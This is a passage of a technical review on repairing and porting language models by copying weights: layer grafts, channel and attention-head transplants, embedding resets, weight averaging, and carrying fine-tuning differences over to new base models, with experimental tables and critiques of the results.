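*FeatCal* (2026), a method for correcting merged models, provides a way to describe the problem. It splits the error at each layer into two parts. If f is the layer's computation and x its input, the difference between a repaired model's output and the donor's is:

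f(repaired)(x(repaired)) − f(donor)(x(donor)) = local mismatch + inherited drift

- **Local mismatch** is f(repaired)(x(donor)) − f(donor)(x(donor)), the error caused by the layer's own weights.
- **Inherited drift** is f(repaired)(x(repaired)) − f(repaired)(x(donor)), the error caused by different inputs from earlier layers.

Copying a whole layer eliminates its local mismatch, because the layer then computes the same function in both versions, but it doesn't reduce the drift inherited from earlier layers. The layers after it then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

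If this explanation is right, copying should work better when the two models represent text in similar ways at the point where their layers meet. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, tested this with 135 layer transplants in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The donors were copies of the same model with some layers altered. Han counted a transplant as successful if perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, stayed below twice its original value.

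By this standard, 64% of the transplants succeeded. Similarity between the two models' representations predicted success fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79. But transplants near the output, such as at layers 20 and 21 of 24, failed even when the representations were almost identical. Han's explanation is that these layers turn small mismatches into large changes in the answer. Artificially altered donors may not behave like real updates, so these figures are only a rough guide.

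Averaging the layers next to the copied ones makes the transition more gradual, but Bandarkar and colleagues found no significant benefit from it. They suspect that their models hadn't trained long enough to diverge, and that averaging would help after longer training. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026) instead trains the copied layers together with one neighbour on each side, so the repair is no longer training-free. For three copied layers in GPT-2, this means training about 28.5% of the model's weights.

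Mismatch also makes failed copies hard to interpret. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), researchers copied single layers from a GPT-2-type model trained on simple stories into similar models trained on program code, then measured how well the models' internal representations predicted human brain activity. Only two of 360 comparisons showed a significant change, and those two were in opposite directions. According to the paper, this does not show that single layers carry nothing, because each copied layer had to work within a network it had not been trained with.

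### Grafts from different stages of training

The most detailed evidence on the position of copied layers comes from Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They call copying consecutive layers a graft. They asked whether the layers whose internal organization changes most during reasoning training are also the ones that improve reasoning when grafted into another model.

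One set of experiments used OLMo 3 7B, whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training. The experiments copied weights from eight later checkpoints, saved during training on reasoning, into the earlier pretrained model. A repair would instead copy older weights into a newer model. The experiments aimed to show where and when a new skill becomes transferable, and did not test whether a lost skill can be restored.

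Lee and colleagues copied seven of the 32 layers at a time, at 13 positions, and tested each resulting model on 87 MATH-500 problems in three runs. The model without copied layers solved 34.7 on average. The table shows five positions, with layers numbered from 0. "Fixed" and "broken" count the answers that became right or wrong with the final donor.

| Layers copied | Solved, donor at 1,000 steps | Solved, 8,000 steps | Solved, 20,000 steps | Solved, final donor | Fixed | Broken |
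|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 30.0 | 27.3 | 23.7 | 22.3 | 9.0 | 21.3 |
| 8–14 | 35.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 | 41.7 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| 14–20 | 39.0 | 38.7 | 38.3 | 43.0 | 18.0 | 9.7 |
| 22–28 | 35.0 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 44.7 | 18.7 | 8.7 |
| 24–30 | 36.7 | 42.3 | 25.7 | 12.3 | 4.3 | 26.7 |

With the final donor, grafts at ten of the 13 positions improved the score, so the transferable part of the skill was not confined to one place. Grafting layers 8–14, which Lee and colleagues had singled out for study, raised the score by 8.0 percentage points, while grafting layers 22–28 raised it by 11.5.

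Moving that graft up by two layers, to layers 24–30, turned the gain into a loss of 25.7 points. Grafting at the same position had worked well with the donor from 8,000 steps and became harmful only as the donor trained further. This fits the mismatch explanation, since a later donor has had more time to diverge from the recipient. It also agrees with Han's finding that copying near the output is risky.

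Even the best graft with the final donor turned about a quarter of the correct answers into wrong ones. Some of these changes are due to chance, since words were sampled partly at random and the ungrafted model's score ranged from 30 to 39 between runs. Some of the gains may also come from changes in the form of the answers, because a pretrained model has had little training in answering questions, and answers that repeated themselves or reached the length limit counted as wrong.

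A graft also transferred only a small part of the donor's skill. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, the pretrained model got 9 of 120 answers right and the final donor got 85. Grafting layers 8–14 raised accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 exams by about 2 to 8 percentage points, at most around 15% of the gap between the pretrained model and the donor. The comparison is approximate because the donor could write longer answers.

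### Finding the right layers

Lee and colleagues also grafted layers from reasoning models into six instruction-tuned models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families. To choose the layers, they measured how similar the representations at different points in a network were, and summarized each layer's place in this pattern of similarities as a single number. They selected a run of layers where this number differed most between the pretrained and reasoning-trained models.

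These grafts raised accuracy on the 87 problems by 3.2 points on average. On the other 413 problems in MATH-500, which were not used to choose the layers, five of the six models improved, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. Across three mathematics tests, the models kept 91.9% of the answers they had previously got right, compared with 82.2% when the grafts were the same size but avoided the selected layers. The effect on factual questions from TriviaQA ranged from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 2.8.

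In all 18 comparisons, copying the selected layers worked better than copying the layers whose weights had changed most, by 7.1 points on average. A large Δ is therefore a poor guide to which layers to copy, at least for this purpose. Nobody has compared either way of choosing layers with the activation score that Yoon and colleagues use.

Lee and colleagues' last experiment includes copying layers from an old version into an updated one, as a repair would require. The updated model was UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Copying UltraMedical's layers 13–18 into Llama raised Llama's accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, closing about two-thirds of the gap between the models. Copying the same layers from Llama into UltraMedical hardly changed UltraMedical's score, which went from 73.0% to 73.8%. UltraMedical therefore kept the main gain from its update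 without the six layers that could transfer much of that gain to Llama. Lee and colleagues did not check whether UltraMedical had lost any abilities that the old layers might have restored.

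## Copying smaller parts: channels, attention heads and embedding rows

A whole layer contributes to many abilities, so replacing it can undo an update's gains as well as the damage it did. Copying a smaller part should disturb the model less, provided that part contains what the update damaged. Researchers have tried this with single output channels, attention heads and token embeddings. None of these experiments clearly restored a lost ability in an updated language model, and in one, resetting the affected weights increased the loss.

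### Choosing output channels

Each row of a linear module's weight matrix computes one number in the module's output, and the position of that number is called an output channel. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACT, a method that changes only the rows that compute selected channels. ACT needs a donor model that is good at some ability and a target model that is worse at it, both with the same architecture and tokenizer. In a repair, the old version is the donor and the updated version is the target.

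1. Run both models on the same questions and answers, and record the value of every channel at every token of the answers.
2. For each channel, average the absolute difference between the two models' values.
3. Rank all the channels in the network together and select the top p%. For several abilities, repeat this for each one and combine the selections.
4. Move each selected row a fraction λ of the way towards the donor:

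row(new) = row(target) + λ × (row(donor) − row(target))

If a row is (0.10, −0.20) in the target and (0.20, 0.10) in the donor, λ = 0.4 changes it to (0.14, −0.08). ACT is a hybrid of weight copying and weight averaging, because it copies the selected rows from the donor when λ = 1 and averages only those rows with the donor's when λ is smaller.

This ranking detects outputs that change sign but not size, which the activation score that Yoon and colleagues use for whole modules misses. Both methods can rank a channel or module high merely because earlier layers give it different inputs.

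The ranking also favours modules that output large numbers, because it compares raw values across the whole network. This could give the output head a large influence. It has one channel per vocabulary token, which is about 152,000 of the 1.75 million channels in Qwen2.5-7B.

### The recovery test

Jin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the target and the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the donor. They wanted to raise the math model's science scores in nine languages, such as Arabic, Thai and Swahili, without losing its mathematical ability in English and Chinese. Both models descend from the same base model, but neither is an update of the other, so the experiment only approximates repairing an updated model.

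For each of the nine languages, they selected the top 1% of channels on science questions. Together, the selected rows contained 4.73% of the model's weights, and λ was 0.4. The table shows the results without further training. For recovery and preservation, the general model counts as the old version.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Recovery | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model (donor) | 78.0% | 25.5% | 100% | 0% |
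| Math model (target) | 88.2% | 12.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Task arithmetic | 87.6% | 13.4% | 8% | 94% |
| TIES | 88.4% | 13.0% | 5% | 102% |
| DARE | 88.6% | 13.2% | 7% | 104% |
| ACT | 87.4% | 16.0% | 28% | 92% |

ACT recovered at least three times as much as any other method, though its mathematics score fell slightly. However, the science scores probably don't measure scientific ability. The questions come from *BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual test suite that includes translations of 448 graduate-level questions from a test called GPQA. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the donor did no better, at 25.5%.

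Guessing on every question would score about 25%. The math model scored only 12.3%, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. The repaired model's whole gain could come from more of its answers being readable, since guessing alone would produce both scores if the math model gave readable answers to about 49% of the questions and the repaired model to about 64%.

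That would not be surprising, since the prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning in the language of the question. Huang, Zhu and colleagues found that small reasoning models tended to repeat tokens when they reasoned in languages other than English. Counting the readable answers from each model would show how much of ACT's gain came from this. Getting a model to finish its answers in Thai or Telugu is useful, but it is not the same as restoring scientific reasoning.

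The selected channels also suggest that ACT mainly restored language. Jin and colleagues report that 81% of the channels selected for Arabic science were also selected for Arabic mathematics, but only 27% were also selected for English science. They take the low overlap between languages as evidence that abilities occupy separate channels. Given these overlaps, the channels selected for Arabic science may mostly be ones that matter for writing Arabic.

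#### How they chose the settings

Jin and colleagues searched over nine values of λ and values of p in steps of 1% up to 10% and 5% above that. That makes about 250 combinations, if they tried them all. They name no separate data for this search, so they may have chosen the settings on the test questions, which would exaggerate the gain. But ACT's lead over the other methods doesn't depend on a single setting. With λ fixed at 0.5, it recovered more than TIES and DARE when the methods transferred up to 10% of the weights, and when they transferred 50% or more.

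Task arithmetic should turn the math model into the general model as λ approaches 1, but in Jin and colleagues' tests it failed to reach the general model's performance even at high values of λ. They suggest the cause is a mismatch between the models' configurations. A configuration contains settings that are not weights, such as how the model represents each token's position, so copying or averaging weights doesn't transfer them. It therefore helps to compare the two configuration files before attempting a repair.

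#### A test with less separation between abilities

Jin and colleagues also combined three fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, which specialised in mathematics, science and code. ACT averaged 41.8% across the three subjects, compared with 41.6% for both task arithmetic and DARE. To reach this score, ACT selected the top 90% of channels for each subject, so it was no longer limited to a small part of the model. In these models, the top 1% of channels for any two subjects overlapped by 82% to 89%. The separation between abilities in the Qwen models is therefore not a general property of language models, and it may mostly be a separation between languages.

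A short round of training after the transfer raised the Qwen model's science score to 19.2%, which is still below the level of guessing.

### Transplanting attention heads

An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own part of the query, key, value and output matrices. The query and key weights determine which earlier tokens the head draws on, and the value and output weights determine what information it passes on. Copying a head includes all four parts. ACT can copy a row of the query matrix without the matching row of the key matrix, although the head multiplies the outputs of the two rows together.

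In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) transplanted single attention heads between training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. They studied sentences such as "After Anna and Paul arrived, Paul handed the keys to", where the next word should be "Anna". Early in training, the models went through a phase of favoring the repeated name, "Paul". At its worst checkpoint, the 160-million-weight model chose the correct name only 32% of the time. The finished models nearly always chose correctly.

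Dahiya and Blondin found the head in each finished model that contributed most to the correct choice. They then copied each head's final weights into the same position in the early checkpoint and left everything else unchanged. These heads work by lowering the score of the repeated name. The table shows the correct name's score minus the repeated name's score, averaged over the test sentences. A positive number means the model scores the correct name higher on average.

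| Model | Early checkpoint | With one final head | Finished model | Gap closed | Gap closed by eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

With the transplanted head, the models chose the correct name 69%, 89% and 81% of the time. Copying eight random heads helped little, so the gain did not come just from inserting well-trained weights. But the random selection excluded the twenty heads that most directly favour the correct name, so other well-chosen heads might also have helped. In the 410M model, adding eight such heads closed 88.1% of the gap.

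The head also had to compute something new. Multiplying the early head's output by sixteen still left the 160M and 410M models below chance.

These results are impressive because a single head, one of 144 in the smallest model, worked in a network from more than 140,000 training steps earlier. But the transplants, like the layer grafts in OLMo 3, did the reverse of a repair. They copied later weights into an earlier checkpoint to supply a skill the model had not yet learned.

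Another result suggests that copying one head would seldom be enough. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the chosen head's output in the finished models with its average, the models still chose the correct name 78%, 90% and 99% of the time. Other parts of the network evidently support the same skill, and an update that caused a large drop in accuracy on this task would probably have damaged several of them.

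### Resetting token embeddings

Han, Song and Park (2026) ran the most direct test of a local reset in *A Deafening Silence*. They studied the output embeddings, which are the rows of weights in the output head. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying the last layer's output, h, by that token's row. A higher score means a higher probability.

Han and colleagues trained models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, mostly on 40 million tokens of Korean text. They defined forgetting as the rise in prediction error on the older kinds of text, such as English and code.

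Freezing different parts of the models during training showed where the forgetting came from. In five models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights in the layers prevented at most 12%. Most of the forgetting that freezing could prevent without making the models worse at learning Korean therefore came from the embeddings of tokens that were rare or absent in the new text.

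The reason lies in how training treats those tokens. The gradient for a token's row is:

- (p − 1) × h if the token is the correct next one
- p × h if it is not

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the token. A token that never occurs in the Korean text is never correct, so training always pushes its score down. Each gradient is tiny because p is tiny, but the gradients all point in much the same direction. Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each change by the typical size of recent gradients, so a steady gradient of 0.000001 moves a weight about as far as a steady gradient of 0.001.

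After training, 66% to 81% of the movement in the absent tokens' rows, measured by squared size, lay along a single direction, compared with 3% to 13% for common tokens.

This looks like an ideal case for a local repair. The affected rows are easy to identify by counting tokens, and most of their movement has a simple form. But none of the attempts to reverse it worked:

- **Subtracting the shared direction** recovered 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting in three models, at the best strength for each. Removing it completely cost between 7.7% and 133.6% of the new learning. A loss above 100% means that the model became worse at Korean than it was before the update.
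- **Moving the rows part of the way back** to their old values recovered at most 3.5%, in a model that uses the same table for input and output embeddings. It recovered nothing in models with separate tables.
- **Resetting the rows completely** made forgetting worse. At six points during the training of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the reset increased forgetting by between 12.3% and 68.7%, and the damage grew as training continued.

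Averaging all the weights worked much better. The table shows the results for the Qwen model trained on Korean, where α is the updated version's share of the average.

| α | Forgetting recovered | New learning lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 22.1% | |
| 0.8 | 41.0% | |
| 0.7 | 57.0% | |
| 0.5 | 81.0% | 29.9% |

Han and colleagues report only the smallest and largest shares of new learning that were lost. The midpoint result is close to what parabola-shaped loss functions would give, which is 75% of the lost capability recovered and 25% of the new learning lost. In a Pythia model trained on mathematics, which had lost much less capability, the same five values of α recovered between 14.0% and 100.5% of it and removed up to 24.3% of the new learning.

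These averaging results come from one checkpoint per model. The training text for the averaging and row-reset runs included 1% old data, but the text for the experiments on subtracting the shared direction did not. Comparing averaging with row resets is therefore fairer than comparing all the methods.

### Drift and compensation

To explain why the resets failed, Han and colleagues split the movement of each absent token's row into the drift along the shared direction and a remainder. Removing only the drift left forgetting almost unchanged, but removing only the remainder multiplied it by 1.6 to 2.4 in the three models trained on Korean. They conclude that the remainder compensates for the drift and protects the model's old abilities while the embeddings move.

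Averaging two versions of a model can work when a more selective edit fails. Suppose one change lowers an old token's score by 3 and another raises it by 2, for a net drop of 1. Undoing only the increase makes the drop 3. Undoing only the decrease leaves the score 2 points too high, which could make the model predict English words in Korean text. Averaging the two versions equally halves both changes, so the net drop shrinks to 0.5.

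The account is plausible but incomplete. A complete reset removes both the drift and the remainder from a row. If these two changes compensated only for each other, resetting the rows would have been harmless. But the reset increased forgetting, so some of the compensating changes must be elsewhere, either in the rows of other tokens or in the layers that produce h. Han and colleagues looked for signs of compensation in the layers and found an alignment of 0.248. This is well above the 0.03 expected by chance but below the threshold of 0.3 they had set in advance, so they treat the question as open.

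"Compensation" may also be a misleading name, because in the runs without old data, nothing in the training rewarded retaining English. The remainder may only keep the rows compatible with the changed layers.

On either reading, the weights where forgetting arises during training can be the wrong ones to repair afterwards. Freezing them from the start means the rest of the network never adapts to changes in them, whereas resetting them after training removes changes that the rest has already adapted to. Copying back any part of the network carries this risk, whether the part is a channel, a head or a whole layer. The growing damage from the row resets suggests that the risk increases with the length of the update.

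Some local copies do work. Copying whole layers improved mathematics in Swahili more than averaging did, and the head transplants worked across most of a training run. Palit and colleagues restored many hidden facts by subtracting one dominant direction in every matrix, which may have kept the parts of the network compatible. Han and colleagues tried this only in the embeddings of absent tokens. The two teams studied different kinds of forgetting, so the comparison is only suggestive.

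Han and colleagues' own solution is to change one Adam setting for the output head during the update. This removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of their eight models, but it can't help someone who has only the finished weights.

### Are skills localised enough to copy?

Several experiments show that small parts of a network can have large effects on a skill. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 13 classification tasks. For each task, they copied about 0.01% of the fine-tuned weights, fewer than 8,500 numbers, into the original model. With the larger training sets, the resulting models averaged 91.3% accuracy on single-sentence tasks and 80.9% on tasks that compare two sentences, compared with 92% and 84.3% for the fully fine-tuned models.

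Finding these weights took 100 steps of gradient-based search on examples of the task. Choosing the weights that had changed most worked much worse, consistent with the results from copying channels and layers. The search failed on models fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a widely used form of Adam, unless training included a penalty for changing the weights. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on eight tasks together, separate regions appeared even with AdamW. So whether copying a small set of weights can transfer a skill depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

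Their experiments also compared this fine-grained copying with weight averaging on data unlike the training examples. Copying better balanced performance on familiar and unfamiliar data for one pair of tasks, while averaging did so for another.

Other researchers switch off attention heads and measure what the model can no longer do. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), switching off 50 heads in Llama 3.1 8B reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems in four languages from 60.7% to 13.1% or 2.5%, depending on which of two types of head the researchers chose. Switching off 50 random heads reduced it to 42.0%. The chosen heads matter for more than mathematics, because the model's score on a reading test also fell, from 31.7 to 23.5 or 18.7.

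*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar overlap. Its experiments used film reviews to identify heads that help a model recognise a task. Removing the top 3% of these heads from three Llama models reduced accuracy on three other classification tasks to nearly zero. Guessing among the valid labels would have scored higher, so the models had probably stopped giving valid labels. An update that damaged such heads could harm performance on many tasks, and restoring the heads might recover performance on all of them without bringing back any knowledge.

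Experiments that transfer activations instead of weights provide even narrower evidence. In *The Key Handoff* (2026), inserting the activation changes from eight attention heads nearly reproduced the effect of a lookup in Nemotron-H, a model that combines attention with other layer types. The insertion affects only the prompt being processed. It shows which heads carry the information, but not whether their old weights would work in an updated model.

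A skill can also depend on a part of the network that the update never damaged. Switching off an attention head shows whether the skill depends on it, but only a comparison of the two versions can show whether the update made the head worse. A convincing test of fine-grained copying would start with a real update that caused a loss well above the level of guessing, copy selected parts from the old version, and compare the result with random selections of the same size and with averaging at several values of α. None of the experiments described here does all of this, so averaging remains the better first attempt.

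## Carrying earlier fine-tuning over to a new base model

A company may fine-tune an open model for its own work, only for the developer to release a better base model. The new base lacks the company's fine-tuning. Repeating it takes compute, and privacy rules may have forced the company to delete the training examples. If the company still has the old base and its own fine-tuned model, it can try adding the difference between them to the new base:

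W(result) = W(new base) + D, where D = W(old fine-tuned) − W(old base)

If Δ is the change from the old base to the new one, the result equals W(old base) + Δ + D, so both changes apply at full strength. Averaging the old fine-tuned model with the new base at α = 0.5 would give W(old base) + ½Δ + ½D, which halves both the developer's improvements and the customisation. An invented 2 × 2 matrix shows the difference:

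| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Old base | 0.50, −0.20 | 0.10, 0.30 |
| Old fine-tuned | 0.53, −0.20 | 0.10, 0.26 |
| D | 0.03, 0 | 0, −0.04 |
| New base | 0.48, −0.15 | 0.14, 0.31 |
| New base + D | 0.51, −0.15 | 0.14, 0.27 |
| Average of old fine-tuned and new base | 0.505, −0.175 | 0.12, 0.285 |

The matrices must have the same shapes, and D must still mean the same thing in the new base. If the new base had its two rows in the opposite order, the change of 0.03 would affect the wrong output. The method also assumes that fine-tuning the new base would have changed its weights in roughly the same way.

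### From Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1

*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 8B versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1, each available as a base model and an instruction-tuned one. Lin and colleagues added the 3.0 fine-tuning difference to the 3.1 base, and the 3.1 difference to the 3.0 base. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) also adds the Llama 3 difference to the Llama 3.1 base. The table shows Lin and colleagues' scores in percent.

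| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| 3.1 base + 3.0 difference | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| 3.0 base + 3.1 difference | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |

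The transfer raised the 3.1 base model's GPQA score by 10.7 points, to slightly above 3.1 Instruct's. The base model had scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the gain probably came from more readable answers. The gain is also less impressive because the old Instruct model had already scored 31.5%.

For someone deciding whether to upgrade, the old fine-tuned model is the more useful comparison. Against 3.0 Instruct, the transferred model gained 6.7 points on IFEval and about one each on MATH and GPQA, but lost 1.3 on GSM8K. It scored far below 3.1 Instruct on MATH, apparently because 3.1 Instruct's improvement there came mostly from Meta's newer fine-tuning rather than the new base. The reverse transfer supports this, since adding the 3.1 difference to the old base raised MATH from 17.3% to 44.7%.

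The weight difference transfers losses as well as skills. Instruction tuning lowered Llama 3.0's MMLU score by 1.8 points, and adding the same weight difference to the Llama 3.1 base model lowered its score by 1.7 points.

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 15,000 examples in each of three languages and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. They tested the models on Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU on which guessing scores 25%.

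| Language | 3.0 Instruct | 3.0 fine-tuned | 3.1 Instruct | 3.1 Instruct + difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 23.1 | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Turkish | 30.8 | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |
| Sinhala | 23.3 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

The transfer improved Llama 3.1 by 4.7 points in Malagasy and 15.5 in Turkish, although the Turkish result only matched that of the old fine-tuned model. In Sinhala, the new release was already better than the old fine-tuned model, and the transfer slightly lowered its score. It therefore makes sense to compare those two models first, because there may be nothing worth carrying over if the new release is already better.

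### PortLLM and low-rank patches

Khan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PortLLM*, used the same sum with LoRA, which stores the fine-tuning difference, or patch, as a product of two thin matrices, D = BA. Their patches for Mistral 7B had rank 8 and contained about 21 million numbers. To simulate a new release, they trained the base model further on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, and then added the old patch unchanged.

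| Task | Updated base | Old fine-tuned | Updated base, fine-tuned again | Updated base + old patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 87.5 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| RTE | 75.1 | 87.7 | 89.9 | 89.2 |
| Winogrande | 75.1 | 86.0 | 86.1 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 15.2 | 34.0 | 35.0 | 41.3 |

On six of the seven tasks, the patched model came within about one point of a model that was fine-tuned again, and on GSM8K it scored 6.4 points higher. Adding the patch took 30 seconds of GPU time and 29 GB of memory, compared with about 41 GPU-hours and 351 GB for fine-tuning on one of the tasks. Results were similar with Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and when the simulated update changed all of Mistral's weights instead of using LoRA.

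Khan and colleagues argue that the old patch works because it is almost the same as the one new fine-tuning would produce. They found the difference between the two patches to be about 80 to 190 times smaller than the patched model's weights. But patches are small compared with the weights, so even two unrelated patches could differ by this little. The difference should be compared with the size of the patch instead. The accuracy results are better evidence, although a short round of extra training changes a base model much less than many real releases do. *ReLoRA* (2026) objects that direct reuse may miss interactions between the base model's changes and the patch, and instead adapts the old patch with further training.

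### How far apart the versions can be

To test larger gaps between versions, Lin and colleagues treated five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B as successive releases, three from its main pretraining and two from a second stage with better text and more science and mathematics. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added the resulting change in weights to each of the other four. The table shows GSM8K accuracy, with one column for each receiving checkpoint.

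| Source of the difference | Stage 1, 300K steps | Stage 1, 600K | Stage 1, 929K | Stage 2, 6K | Stage 2, 12K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Stage 1, 300K | | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Stage 1, 600K | 19.0 | | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Stage 1, 929K | 14.3 | 25.0 | | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Stage 2, 6K | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | | 77.1 |
| Stage 2, 12K | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | |
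| Direct fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Transferring fine-tuning between the two second-stage checkpoints worked about as well as fine-tuning directly. The weight difference from the end of stage 1 gave these checkpoints less than half the gain of direct fine-tuning, and the two earlier differences destroyed most of their mathematical ability.

Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between linearly connected models, and that stronger base models make better use of the transferred fine-tuning. Distance between models can't alone explain the results in the table, because it is the same in both directions and the effects were not. Transferring the fine-tuning difference from the last stage 1 checkpoint to second-stage checkpoints helped them, while transferring theirs to the stage 1 checkpoint slightly hurt it.

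A failed transfer can still be a good starting point for more training. The final checkpoint scored 19.6% with the oldest difference added, but fine-tuning raised this to 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for fine-tuning the same checkpoint without the difference. Fine-tuning requires training data, whereas adding the difference alone does not.

### Realigning the difference first

Adding a task vector directly to a new model can fail when the old and new models store similar information in different coordinates. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, compared two image models of the same shape with different pretraining data. The models grouped inputs in similar ways, but their activations barely matched position by position.

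TransFusion, from Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, reorders D to fit the new base. It has three steps and needs no data:

1. Match each attention head in the old base with one in the new base by comparing the singular values of their query, key and value matrices. These values don't depend on the order of rows or columns.
2. Reorder the units within each matched head, and the neurons in the feed-forward layers, so that the old weights line up with the new ones as closely as possible.
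3. Apply the same reordering to D and add it to the new base.

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, adding the old fine-tuning difference unchanged lowered a new image model's accuracy from 46.0% to 24.0%. TransFusion, which reorders the difference before adding it, raised accuracy to 49.6%. On satellite photographs, the new model scored 49.0% alone, 41.4% with plain addition and 54.0% with TransFusion. TransFusion avoided these losses but transferred little of the skill, since the old fine-tuned models scored well above 95% on both tasks.

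A model's coordinates can also be rotated relative to another's, so that one number in the old model corresponds to a combination of several in the new one. Theseus, from Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, estimates these rotations by running both base models on the same inputs. For each module, it finds the rotation R(in) that best maps the old model's inputs onto the new model's, and R(out) for the outputs. The transferred difference is then:

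D(new) = R(out)ᵀ × D × R(in)

The rotations can be rectangular, so the two models may have different widths. (The paper prints the transposes the other way round, which doesn't work for matrices of different sizes.)

On eight image tasks with two models of the same shape, the new model averaged 60.3%. Plain addition raised this to 60.6%, TransFusion to 61.5% and Theseus to 75.5%, using 20 examples per class. Fine-tuning the new model directly gave 92.3%. Plain addition did no harm because the researchers chose the best multiplier for D each time, and a multiplier near zero leaves the new model almost unchanged.

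*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) describes a third approach, GradFix, which discards the entries of D that conflict with the new model's gradients on a few labelled examples. GradFix reached 73.7% in the same comparison. Son and colleagues' BiCo resembles Theseus but uses gradients to align the output side.

For language, Rinaldi and colleagues moved the weight differences from fine-tuning T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large and trained a new classifier on top of each encoder. With 20 batches of examples, the transfer raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 79.9% on five tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. With 100 batches, it raised accuracy only from 81.9% to 85.8%, because the classifier could learn more of the task by itself.

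### When the architecture changes

Chen and colleagues describe personal adapters on phones, which are small LoRA patches trained on a user's own labelled history. Many of these patches cannot be attached to a new base model that lacks matching modules, as in the update from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B. A method can then try to reproduce the fine-tuning's effect on the model's activations instead of moving the weights.

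*From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Ariadne. It pairs the old model's layers with the new model's by relative depth and measures how fine-tuning changed each old layer's output on a set of inputs. It rotates these changes into the new model's coordinates, then uses regression to calculate a change to one feed-forward matrix per layer that would have the same effect.

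The language tests used different sizes of Qwen2.5 rather than successive releases. Using Ariadne to move instruction tuning from the 0.5-billion-weight model to the 1.5-billion one raised the average IFEval score from 25.4% to 43.5%, while Theseus and BiCo reached about 32%. Little of the gain in mathematics transferred. Fine-tuning raised the 1.5-billion model's GSM8K score by 14.6 points, but transferring that tuning with Ariadne added only 1.2 points to the 3-billion model's score and 0.9 to the 0.5-billion model's.

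Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, leave the new model's weights unchanged and translate its activations while it runs. Command-V works with adapters that modify a layer's activations, not its weights:

1. Run both models on 1,030 general prompts and record each layer's activations at the last token.
2. Pair layers by relative depth and use least squares to calculate two converters for each pair, one in each direction.
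3. When the new model processes a prompt, convert its activation into the old model's coordinates, let the old adapter calculate its change, convert that change back and add it.

Calculating all the converters took about six seconds on a laptop processor. They add about 353 million numbers when an adapter moves between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Because each converter is calculated from 1,030 prompts, it can carry at most 1,030 independent directions, while the larger model's activations have 4,096.

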